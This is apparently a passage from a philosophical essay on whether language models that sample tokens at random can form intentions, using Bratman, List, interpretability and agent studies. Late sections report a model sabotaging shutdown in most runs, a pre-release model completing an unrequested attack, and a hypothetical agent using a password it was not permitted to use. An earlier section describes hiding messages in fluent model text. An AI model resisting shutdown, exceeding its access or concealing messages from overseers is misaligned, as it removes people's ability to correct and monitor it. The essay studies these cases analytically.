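A model that invents a different route each time is a more troubling case. If one answer names a bus that doesn't exist and the next a ferry, it is hard to find any belief about the journey that the model could be trying to express. Sampling exposes this problem but doesn't cause it, because at temperature 0 the model would invent the same route every time and still have no more information about the journey.

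### A choice, a detail or a slip

The same kind of draw can play different parts within a single sentence. Suppose a user asks a model to recommend one of two novels, *Emma* or *Persuasion*, and it answers, "I'd start with *Emma*, by Jane Austen." Three of the draws might have gone like this:

| What came up | What else could have come up | What the draw seems to affect |
|---|---|---|
| "start" (0.5) | "begin" (0.5) | The wording |
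| "Emma" (0.5) | "Persuasion" (0.5) | Which book the model recommends |
| "Austen" (0.999) | "Eyre" (0.001) | Whether the model gets the author right |

The model would have made the same recommendation if it had drawn "begin", so this draw fills in a detail, as Bratman's choice between a cab and a bus did. If it had drawn "Persuasion", it would have recommended a different book. If the model can intend to recommend anything, chance entered here while the intention was forming. Drawing "Jane Eyre" would be more like Ruth's muscle jerk, which spoiled something she was already set on doing.

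So sampling can play a part both in forming an intention and in carrying one out. The first two draws have the same probabilities, but different things depend on them. The model might already have been set on *Emma* before it wrote "start", in which case the second draw could have spoiled a plan instead of making a choice. To find out, researchers have to look for plans inside the model, because next-token probabilities don't reveal them.

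Slips are a danger in long answers. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1 per cent chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad token is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Developers therefore often exclude the least likely tokens. One common method keeps tokens in order, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to a set total. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1 and the set total is 0.9, this method drops the third token and gives the other two probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. It resembles Bratman's filter in ruling out options before the choice, but it excludes them because they are unlikely, not because they conflict with a plan.

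Once the model has written "Emma", that word affects every later score. The model will probably praise the heroine's wit rather than the autumnal mood of *Persuasion*. If it keeps to its recommendation when the user hesitates, and chooses examples to support it, the recommendation does much of what an intention does. It wouldn't matter that a fair draw had produced *Emma*, just as it doesn't matter how the shopper came to reach for the left-hand tin.

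### Twenty questions

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a case where that kind of commitment is missing. In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model says it has thought of an object, and the user gives up after a dozen questions. The model says the object was a teapot. The user then regenerates that reply, and this time the model says it was a kettle, which fits the earlier answers equally well.

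An honest human player settles on one object at the start of the guessing game, but the model doesn't have to. It can just keep each answer consistent with the earlier ones until it has to name an object that fits them all. If it plays this way, its claim to have thought of an object is false, even though each later answer looked like evidence for it.

Sampling makes the missing commitment easy to see, but doesn't cause it. At temperature 0, the model would say "teapot" in every replay of the last reply, even if it hadn't settled on a teapot when the game began. An experimenter could check by going back to the moment when the model claimed to have chosen, and then asking different questions. The object should stay the same if the model had really chosen one, but may change if the model is making it up as it goes.

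The model does have a limited commitment to stay consistent with the answers it has already given. If it has said that the object is in the kitchen, it won't reveal a bicycle. This commitment leaves the object open for as long as possible. A person could play the same way with a clear intention to cheat. We needn't suppose that the model is cheating, but its failure to pick an object doesn't prove that it has no aims.

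A reasoning model can play honestly by writing "teapot" in its hidden working before the first question. If the program keeps that text in the conversation, the model can base every answer on a teapot, and replays of the last reply should nearly always reveal one. But some services discard the hidden working after each reply. The model would then have only the visible answers, and might reveal a kettle instead. So whether such a model has a lasting commitment may depend on whether an engineer has set up the program to keep its hidden working.

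A note in hidden text can be a real commitment even though it is outside the model. Ruth could play the game by writing "teapot" on a slip of paper in case she forgot, and she would still have chosen an object. The note counts as a commitment because it limits what she says next. A random draw may have put "teapot" rather than "kettle" in the model's note, but that doesn't make the model's later answers any less consistent with it.

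### Words forced by a hidden message

A sceptic might say that a sampled text is like one that somebody else has dictated. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2025) present a method close to this, which uses every token choice in a model's passage to encode another text. In one example, a recipe for roast boar conceals an attack on Julius Caesar. The passages were generally fluent, though not always. When Norelli and Bronstein compared some of them with 1,000 real Reddit posts, the probabilities the model assigned to them fell within the range for the real posts.

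A reader who looked for someone who meant the boar recipe would find no one. Norelli and Bronstein compare reading it to reading *La Disparition*, the novel Georges Perec wrote without the letter "e", where readers may suspect that a sentence is there only because it obeys the rule. They argue that ordinary sampling isn't very different, because the model must adapt at every step to the result of an outside source of chance, and so it too writes under a constraint unrelated to the text's subject.

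Norelli and Bronstein's own analysis suggests that sampling varies the text most where the model gives no word a high probability, whereas a hidden message can displace even a very probable word. After a sentence about the Gallic wars that ends with "Gaius Julius", a good model gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95 per cent, so ordinary sampling will almost always produce it. They estimate that a hidden message would select the model's top-ranked word only about 40 per cent of the time, even there. The hidden message is therefore more like the neurophysiologist who decides what a patient's arm will do, and sampling is more like the noise in the patient's own nerves.

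A constraint also doesn't prevent a writer from meaning what she says. A poet who needs a rhyme for "moon" may end up writing about June and still mean it. Perec planned a whole novel around his missing letter. The boar recipe is different because, as far as we can tell, no one was trying to say anything about boar.

The experiment does weaken one argument for thinking that models have intentions, which is that a coherent text suggests its writer was following a plan. A model can produce a coherent passage even when its scores did little to determine the words, because it adjusts each new set of scores to the words already chosen. Coherence is therefore weak evidence that the model intended to say that particular thing.

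### A model asked to be unpredictable

Ruth used a coin in matching pennies because she didn't want the stallholder to predict her choices. Random sampling might seem to give a language model a built-in coin. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use it.

In one task, a model had to guard four servers, A to D, by choosing one to inspect. Its instructions were to choose each server with equal probability, so that an attacker who studied the guard's habits couldn't exploit them. Under this policy, an attack on any server succeeds 75 per cent of the time. The researchers made 1,024 separate requests to each model, in effect replaying the choice 1,024 times. Models in Google's Gemini family chose some servers so rarely that an attacker who noticed could have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time.

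Models also picked some numbers, such as 7 and 42, more often than others. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3 for a random number between 1 and 100 with its reasoning switched off, it gave only 42. Sometimes the option a model picked most often depended on the order in which the researchers listed the options. Changing the temperature didn't remove these biases, and at very high temperatures the models failed to answer in the required form.

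These models pick digits unevenly because they give the ten digits unequal probabilities, not because the random draws are faulty. Gu and colleagues measured the probabilities in one small model and found about two-thirds on a single digit. The version trained only to predict text was much closer to even, with between 5 and 14 per cent on each digit, so later training may have made the bias worse. They switched off the model's reasoning for this measurement because written reasoning may already have fixed the number before the model answers.

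The models did much better when Gu and colleagues supplied a random number. In one prompt, they gave the number 0.639 and asked for one of seven colours. Multiplying by 7 gives about 4.47, which falls in the fifth of seven equal intervals, and the model answered with the fifth colour on the list, purple. All but the smallest models tested could do this reliably for simple lists.

So the models can follow a policy of choosing by chance when someone gives them an outside source of randomness, such as a coin, but they can't use their own sampling as that source. A program may make hundreds of random draws while a model reasons about which server to inspect, and the model still ends up choosing the same one. If these models meant to be unpredictable, they failed because their answers weren't random enough, whereas the usual worry is that chance will stop a system from doing what it intends.

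Unlike Ruth, who decided when to toss her coin and what would depend on it, the model doesn't decide when the program will make a random draw, and it apparently can't arrange for a draw to settle a particular question with particular odds. This also counts against treating sampling as a power of choice. But it doesn't prove that the model lacks intentions, since people can't use the noise in their neurons at will either.

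### Does a model know how random it is?

A related question is whether a model can detect the temperature at which it is running. Comșa and Shanahan asked a Gemini model to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high one, it wrote of hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". Nobody had told the model its temperature, so it inferred the setting from the style the setting had produced. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection in a minimal sense, because the model's report was accurate and was caused by the internal state it described. They chose the examples to clarify the concept and didn't measure how often the model was right.

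Song, Lederman and colleagues did measure it in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). They compare the minimal sense of introspection to showing a patient a thermometer and asking if he has a fever. He may answer correctly, but a nurse could learn the same thing from the thermometer. In their view, a model introspects only if it can find out about itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computing.

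The researchers tested four models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. A second test used only temperatures well below or well above the middle of the range, and the models' judgements were no more accurate than guessing. A model was also no better at judging its own sentences than other models were.

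This is good evidence that these models were judging the style of their sentences, but it doesn't rule out all introspection by language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the evidence on models' access to their own states as mixed. In some experiments, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than another model could.

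Whether a model knows its sampling temperature matters little for intention. Ruth doesn't know how noisy the nerves in her arm are, but she can still throw on purpose. Anscombe thought that people acting intentionally must know what they are doing, but not how their bodies do it. It would matter more if a model couldn't tell a word it intended to write from one produced by an unlucky draw. People usually recognise their own slips of the tongue when they hear them. The experiment with "bread" suggests that some models can do something similar, since they usually disowned the inserted word. However, they may have noticed only that it didn't fit.

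## What would show that a system whose behaviour varies has intentions of its own?

The experiment with "bread" suggests that a model's account of what it meant can mislead. Our impressions of how a system behaves are also a poor guide, partly because variation itself affects them.

Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, report two experiments. In the first, people followed prompts to perform a sequence of actions. Those given a random sequence felt that they had chosen more freely than those given a fixed one, although they had no more say over what they did. In the second, people watched animated figures and judged that those moving in a random sequence were choosing more freely, even when the randomness came largely from the figures' surroundings.

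Variation can also make a machine pass for a person. Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, tested people in pairs, each sitting next to a humanoid robot called iCub. The person and the robot watched a screen, and each pressed a button for one of two colours. Sometimes the other member of the pair controlled the robot from another room, and sometimes a program did. The program's reaction times varied as widely as a person's but were distributed differently. According to the Italian Institute of Technology's *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, participants had to judge who was in control from the timing of button presses alone.

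Participants recognised a human controller more often than chance, but they couldn't reliably recognise the program. Inverse reports that they were right about it half the time, while Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* reports that they were wrong more than half the time. If the second report is correct, participants may simply have leaned towards answering "human". Someone who gave that answer at random 60 per cent of the time would be right about 60 per cent of the human controllers and wrong about 60 per cent of the programs, without noticing any difference between them. In either case, varying the delay before a button press was enough for the program to pass as a person, and such a delay isn't evidence that the program had an aim.

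### When people credit robots with free will

In a chapter of the book by Feltz and colleagues, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias, with Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall, asked what makes people think a robot has free will. They built on a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd, in which a robot called Sal either stole a wallet or returned one. People tended to judge Sal free and responsible when they read that such robots had conscious experiences, and tended not to when they read that the robots had none.

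Nahmias and his co-authors described robots that look, talk and act just like people. In their first study, some of the 324 students read that the robots learned from experience, and others read that the robots came programmed with everything they needed to know. A third group read about humans who behaved in the same ways, for example by apologising for a spilt drink or hesitating between two boxes of cereal. On a scale from 1 to 7, the robots' average ratings for free will and other capacities were near the middle, well below the humans'. Whether the robots could learn made no detectable difference to the ratings, although Räz thinks learning is what gives a machine control.

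In the second study, 278 students read either that the robots really felt pain and emotions or that they only appeared to. Students who read that the feelings were real rated the robots' free will about 0.3 of a point higher, but did not rate their moral responsibility higher. Beliefs about emotions such as guilt, pride and fear statistically explained the whole difference in free will ratings, and beliefs about sensations such as sounds and smells did not help explain it. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people think an agent is free only if things can matter to it.

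The researchers didn't vary emotion separately from the rest of consciousness, so they can't be sure that beliefs about emotion caused the difference. But the robots in both descriptions behaved just like people, so the students weren't judging free will by behaviour alone. Since Ebert and Wegner's participants responded to randomness and these students to what they read about feelings, we need a better way to find out whether a system intends anything.

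### Three conditions and two tests

List thinks we should ask what best explains the system's behaviour. If we can explain what it does much better by treating it as an agent that makes choices, this is evidence that it is one, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He credits a system with free will if we have good reasons of this kind to think it meets his three conditions:

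1. Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action to choose from, at the level of description that mentions beliefs and desires.
3. Causal control: those states make the difference to what it does.

List gives two tests for the third condition, using the example of raising his arm in a committee to vote "yes". The first is that he wouldn't have raised his arm if he hadn't intended to vote "yes". The second is that he would also raise it in other, similar circumstances if he had the same intention. As in the taxi driver's case, a particular arrangement of neurons would fail the first test.

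List doesn't want a simple chess program to meet these conditions. Such a program considers the legal moves and plays the one with the highest score. We could describe this as choosing, but List thinks we could explain the program equally well as a system that goes from each board position to one particular next position, without mentioning goals or choices. He therefore doesn't credit the program, or a thermostat, with free will.

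This exclusion is open to doubt. There are far too many possible positions for anyone to write out the next position for each. A shorter description would probably have to include the rule that the program plays the highest-scoring move, and List acknowledges in a note that the goal may then still be part of the explanation. The program also seems to pass his tests for control. It wouldn't have played a knight move if it hadn't scored that move highest, and it would have played the same move in a similar position if it had scored the move highest there.

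So the exclusion depends on how well we can explain the program without mentioning choice. List says that if an AI system is so complex that we can't in practice explain it that way, we have the same reason to credit it with free will as we have with people. But researchers might later learn to explain every word a language model writes by its internal calculations, which would weaken this reason without changing the model. List would probably reply that even if we had a complete account of a voter's neurons, her preferences would still explain how she voted.

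### Testing an agent that books a table

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as searching websites or sending emails, and see the results. Suppose a user asks such an agent to book a restaurant table for six on Friday. Over 1,000 runs with fresh random draws, it gets the table in 970. In 600 of these it uses the restaurant's website, in 300 it sends an email, and in 70 it uses a separate booking service. List's tests then give different results for the booking and for the route:

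| What the agent does | Would it happen without the goal of getting a table? | Would it happen with that goal in similar circumstances? |
|---|---|---|
| Books a table | No | Nearly always (970 in 1,000) |
| Uses the restaurant's website | No | Often (600 in 1,000) |

The goal explains the booking better than it explains the use of the website, much as Joan's wish to kill Bill explained his death better than it explained the opening of box eight. List doesn't say how often an action must follow from a state for the state to control it. If it had to follow every time, few people would control what they do, but 970 times in 1,000 seems often enough.

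The tests assume that the agent has a goal, but critics doubt that language models have beliefs or goals, because a model may give inconsistent answers when the same question is worded differently. In reply, List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text, so training might produce them even though nobody aimed for that. They think that whether training has done so is largely an empirical question.

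The philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela went further in 2025, arguing that agents built on language models already meet all three conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two cases: Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of existing drones. Martela says that to understand and predict what such agents do, we need to assume they have free will.

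Voyager is a more useful example than a fictional drone, which has whatever abilities its inventor gives it. A language model proposes a task for Voyager, such as making a better pickaxe, and writes a small program to carry it out. We could explain the fixed parts of this cycle by the code that Voyager's designers wrote, but it is hard to explain why Voyager mines iron next without mentioning that it needs iron for the pickaxe. This is reasonable evidence that Voyager has a goal. List says his approach is broadly consistent with Martela's, but he doesn't claim that current systems have free will.

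### Are the conditions enough?

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for free will. It distinguishes three levels. A system with functional autonomy pursues fixed goals flexibly, without a person directing it from moment to moment. A system with strong free will can also revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. A morally responsible system is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons. The paper places all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy.

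One paper argues that revising goals requires caring about values, which requires conscious emotions such as guilt and pride. It also warns that developers could escape blame for a harmful decision by claiming that the system made it.

Some of these criticisms don't apply to List. His tests are meant to show that beliefs and goals are causes, not just summaries of what happens at a lower level. He also distinguishes free will from moral responsibility, which he says requires a capacity for moral thought. The paper cites Nahmias and colleagues as evidence that a system without feelings couldn't be responsible. But their studies measure what people believe about robots, which may be wrong, and in the second study the description of the robots' feelings had no detectable effect on ratings of responsibility.

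The paper may still be right that real free will requires an ability to revise one's goals. But if Mayr is right that animals without language can act on intentions, then acting on an intention doesn't require that ability. So an agent with only functional autonomy might have intentions.

### The same goal by different means

Variation across runs can help to identify a goal. If the booking agent used the restaurant's website every time, it might only have a habit of filling in forms. But it uses three different methods and nearly always gets a table, so getting a table is a better candidate for its goal.

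Things without goals can also reach the same place by different routes. Marbles released from different points on the rim of a bowl all come to rest at the bottom. Unlike a marble, the agent can respond to information about whether it has succeeded. Suppose the user's colleague sends a message halfway through a run saying that she has already booked the table. If the agent was trying to get a table, it should stop, whichever route it was taking. It should stop even if she is mistaken, because its behaviour should depend on what it has reason to believe.

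Ward and colleagues apply a similar idea to means as well as ends. They imagine a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to get beans, operate an espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off. By their test, the robot intends each step that it would skip if someone guaranteed that step's result. A robot that went to get beans when the machine was already full of them would probably not be getting them for the coffee.

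They show that an observer can infer intentions from behaviour in this way if the agent reliably adapts in the best way to such changes. Current agents may not do so. If the booking agent books a second table despite the message, it may never have been trying to get the user a table, or it may have overlooked the message. The observer could repeat the test with a clearer message to find out which.

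Another difficulty is that the user's request stays in the conversation. The model processes the words "book a table for six" again at every step, so the goal may stay fixed only because the words are still there. The goal could still count as an intention, since a written note can be a real commitment. But the test works better for a goal that nobody has written down.

### A rhyme planned in advance

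Researchers have found very small goals of this kind inside language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The model might have written the second line one word at a time and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have picked the rhyme first and written a line that led to it.

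The researchers examined the model's activations at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second. They found patterns for "rabbit" and "habit", which both fit the rhyme. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended with "green", although it no longer rhymed.

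The state came before the word it represented and affected the words in between, as we would expect of a plan. Next-token probabilities can't show this. The state also passes both of List's tests fairly well, because the line changed when the researchers removed the state and followed the new state when they put one in. Random draws could vary the line's wording while the plan still led to the same rhyme.

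But the state falls short of an intention on Bratman's account. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the start of the line, so the model may not yet have settled on one. We would also want to know whether the plan resists change. If an unlucky draw put an awkward word in the middle of the line, a model set on "rabbit" should find a way back to it, while one only leaning towards "rabbit" might switch to "habit". Researchers could test this by inserting such words themselves.

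Later work suggests that not all models plan like this. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani and colleagues found that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, improvised its rhymes. When it wrote code, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar tasks. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen report that larger models in the Qwen-3 family plan more than smaller ones. For instance, they write "an" rather than "a" because they plan to write "accountant" next. But even the larger models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. So we can't infer a plan from a good rhyme, or assume that one model plans because another does.

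### Getting round obstacles

William James compared Romeo with iron filings in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If nothing is in the way, filings move straight towards a magnet and Romeo goes straight to Juliet. The filings press against a card placed between them and the magnet, but Romeo looks for a way over or around a wall built between him and Juliet.

A system gives better evidence of a goal when it changes its method after a failure but still pursues the same end, as *Portia* did when she left the web and came back from above. Persistence alone isn't enough, since a fly can keep hitting a windowpane without trying anything else. The new method should also make sense given what went wrong. If the restaurant's website crashes, an agent that sends an email has found another way to book the table. If it starts writing a review of the restaurant instead, it has lost track of the booking.

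Bratman thinks that intentions should resist reconsideration without being impossible to give up. Voyager's handling of failed tasks has both features. When one of its programs fails, its language model receives the error message, rewrites the program and tries again. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to a different task.

Voyager's designers chose the limit of four, but that doesn't by itself make the persistence theirs, because the limit only determines when Voyager gives up. The language model has to work out how to fix each failed program, and the designers didn't know in advance which programs would fail. List would add that the agent is the whole system and not just the language model, so it doesn't matter that the rule for giving up is outside the model that writes the programs.

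### Acting without a prompt

A booking agent does nothing until somebody asks for a table. List discusses an objection based on this, drawn from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that we shouldn't think of machines as acting independently of people. Nyholm describes what machines do as a collaboration in which people initiate, supervise and manage the machine's agency.

List replies that he claims only that a system can have free will while it is making choices. A system that waits for a prompt between tasks is like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also thinks initiative is a matter of degree. An autonomous drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody had described to it takes more initiative than a self-driving car that waits for a destination.

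List's reply seems right about intention. A waiter who brings water only when a customer asks still brings it on purpose. The request explains why he formed the intention when he did, but he is the one who carries it out. Nyholm's point is stronger when applied to where a goal came from. If an agent only ever pursues what people ask for, its behaviour gives no evidence that it has any goals besides helping with their requests.

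Experimenters have therefore tried leaving agents without a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Szeider ran six models from four companies in a program that kept each one going, gave it a lasting memory and fed its own output back to it. Over 18 runs, the agents showed three main patterns of behaviour: some carried out projects over many cycles, some investigated their own thinking, and others speculated about their own nature. Models often repeated the same pattern across runs, and some did so every time.

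This resembles the experiment with fruit flies in a blank drum and has a similar limit. The researchers could keep the flies' surroundings constant, but they couldn't remove what evolution had put into the flies' brains. Szeider could withhold a task, but a language model needs some text to start from, and its training influences how it continues. An agent told in its starting text that it is autonomous may write what its training data suggest an autonomous machine would write.

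The long projects are the best evidence of intention in this experiment. An agent that chooses a project, stores it in memory and keeps working on it has settled what it will do for a time. The consistency between runs shows that a model has stable tendencies despite random sampling, but a tendency to take up projects isn't an intention to complete any particular one, just as a keen gardener doesn't necessarily intend to plant beans on Saturday.

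### Behaviour that appears in only some runs

Less consistent behaviour is harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested. This rate might seem to reflect a weak intention, a conditional one, or no intention.

"Weak intention" is a misleading description. On Bratman's account, an intention settles what to do, so doing something in 29 per cent of runs doesn't make a system 29 per cent set on doing it. Someone who leaves three in ten dull parties early may be completely set on leaving those three and never think of leaving the others. If a system has intentions, we can infer from the rate at most how readily it forms this one. Even that inference may be wrong, because the system, like Ruth with her hundred throws, may try more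 often than it succeeds.

Her staying at seven parties also doesn't show that she leaves the other three by accident, just as Alice's lying in 700 replays doesn't show that she told the truth by accident in the others.

The intention might instead be conditional. Suppose an agent intends to take a forbidden shortcut whenever the permitted route fails, and the permitted route fails in 30 runs out of 100. The agent will take the shortcut in 30 per cent of runs, even though it follows the same policy every time. Researchers can test this by controlling whether the permitted route fails. If it always fails, the rate of shortcuts should rise to nearly 100 per cent, and if it never fails, the rate should drop to nearly zero.

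An experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, found a large effect of this kind in 2025. The researchers gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The rule "resist unless told not to" describes most of the runs, but it doesn't explain why the model allowed the shutdown in 21 runs without the instruction, or why it resisted in 7 runs despite it. There may be further conditions that nobody has found, or the random draws may have determined what the model did in those runs.

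The remaining possibility is that the system never intends the act at all. One unlikely token might start it on a course that it then continues, because each word affects the scores for the next. To look for this, researchers could restart a run at several points and see how often it ends the same way. Suppose that an agent with a routine task sometimes uses a password it has no permission to use, and that 1,000 restarts from each point give these results:

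| Where the researchers restart the run | Restarts in which the agent uses the password |
|---|---|
| At the beginning | 300 |
| After it finds the password | 330 |
| After it writes in its working that it will use the password | 950 |

Finding the password made little difference to how likely the agent was to use it, but that likelihood had jumped, and the matter was settled, by the time the agent wrote down what it would do. We would expect a sudden rise like this if the agent had formed an intention, but also if a random draw had decided the outcome. If the likelihood had instead risen gradually with each small step, it would be harder to say that the agent was ever set on using the password before it did so.

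A sudden rise isn't conclusive, since an agent that presses the wrong key can also make an outcome almost certain. The researchers would need to combine the restarts with the other kinds of evidence. They could change the password after the agent had written its plan and see whether it looked for another way in. They could also tell it that the task was already finished and see whether it stopped. If it adapted in both cases, it would be acting much more like someone with a plan than someone who had slipped.

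### Whose goals are they?

All this evidence could show that a system has intentions and still leave doubt about whether they are its own, because people chose how to train it. This doubt confuses where a goal comes from with who intends to pursue it. If a manager asks her assistant to book a table, the goal comes from her, but the assistant forms his own intention to book it. He decides how to do it, keeps trying when the line is busy, and stops when he has succeeded. An agent could have an intention of its own in this sense while pursuing a goal that came entirely from a user.

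*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* sets a stricter requirement, taken from Kane, that a free agent be the ultimate source of its own ends. A system whose goal was supplied by a developer could not meet it. According to List, such a requirement would rule out human free will too, because nobody controls everything that formed their character. As *Portia* showed, a goal can also belong to an agent that didn't choose it.

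But a goal isn't a system's own just because it is inside the system, since the surgeon's device was inside Alice. Training usually differs from the device because it shapes a model's goals together with its knowledge and skills, but it can also be narrow. Suppose developers train a model to praise one brand of tea whenever somebody mentions rain. The model might do this reliably, but if the habit had no connection with anything else it pursued, and it never gave up anything or solved any problem to promote the tea, the praise would seem to reflect the developers' intention more than any intention of the model's own.

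A trained goal is more plausibly the system's own if the system weighs it against other goals, pursues it in situations its developers didn't foresee, and sticks to it when nobody has asked it to. This is why unrequested actions are interesting. If a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table and it does, the user's intention explains much of what happened. But no person's intention explains why an agent did a particular thing that neither its users nor its developers wanted. The action may still be a mistake, but if the agent also adapts its methods and gets round obstacles, it can't be carrying out anyone else's intention.

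Some people will say that a goal is an agent's own only if success matters to the agent, as it does to *Portia*. The students in Nahmias and colleagues' study seem to have had something like this in mind when they thought about the robots' emotions. The tests in this section can't show whether anything matters to a language model in that sense, since they concern its behaviour and the causes of that behaviour.

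A system's developers may be to blame for what it does even if it acts on its own intentions. A dog can bite a visitor on its own, without anyone wanting it to, but its owner is still responsible if she knew it was dangerous and left the gate open.
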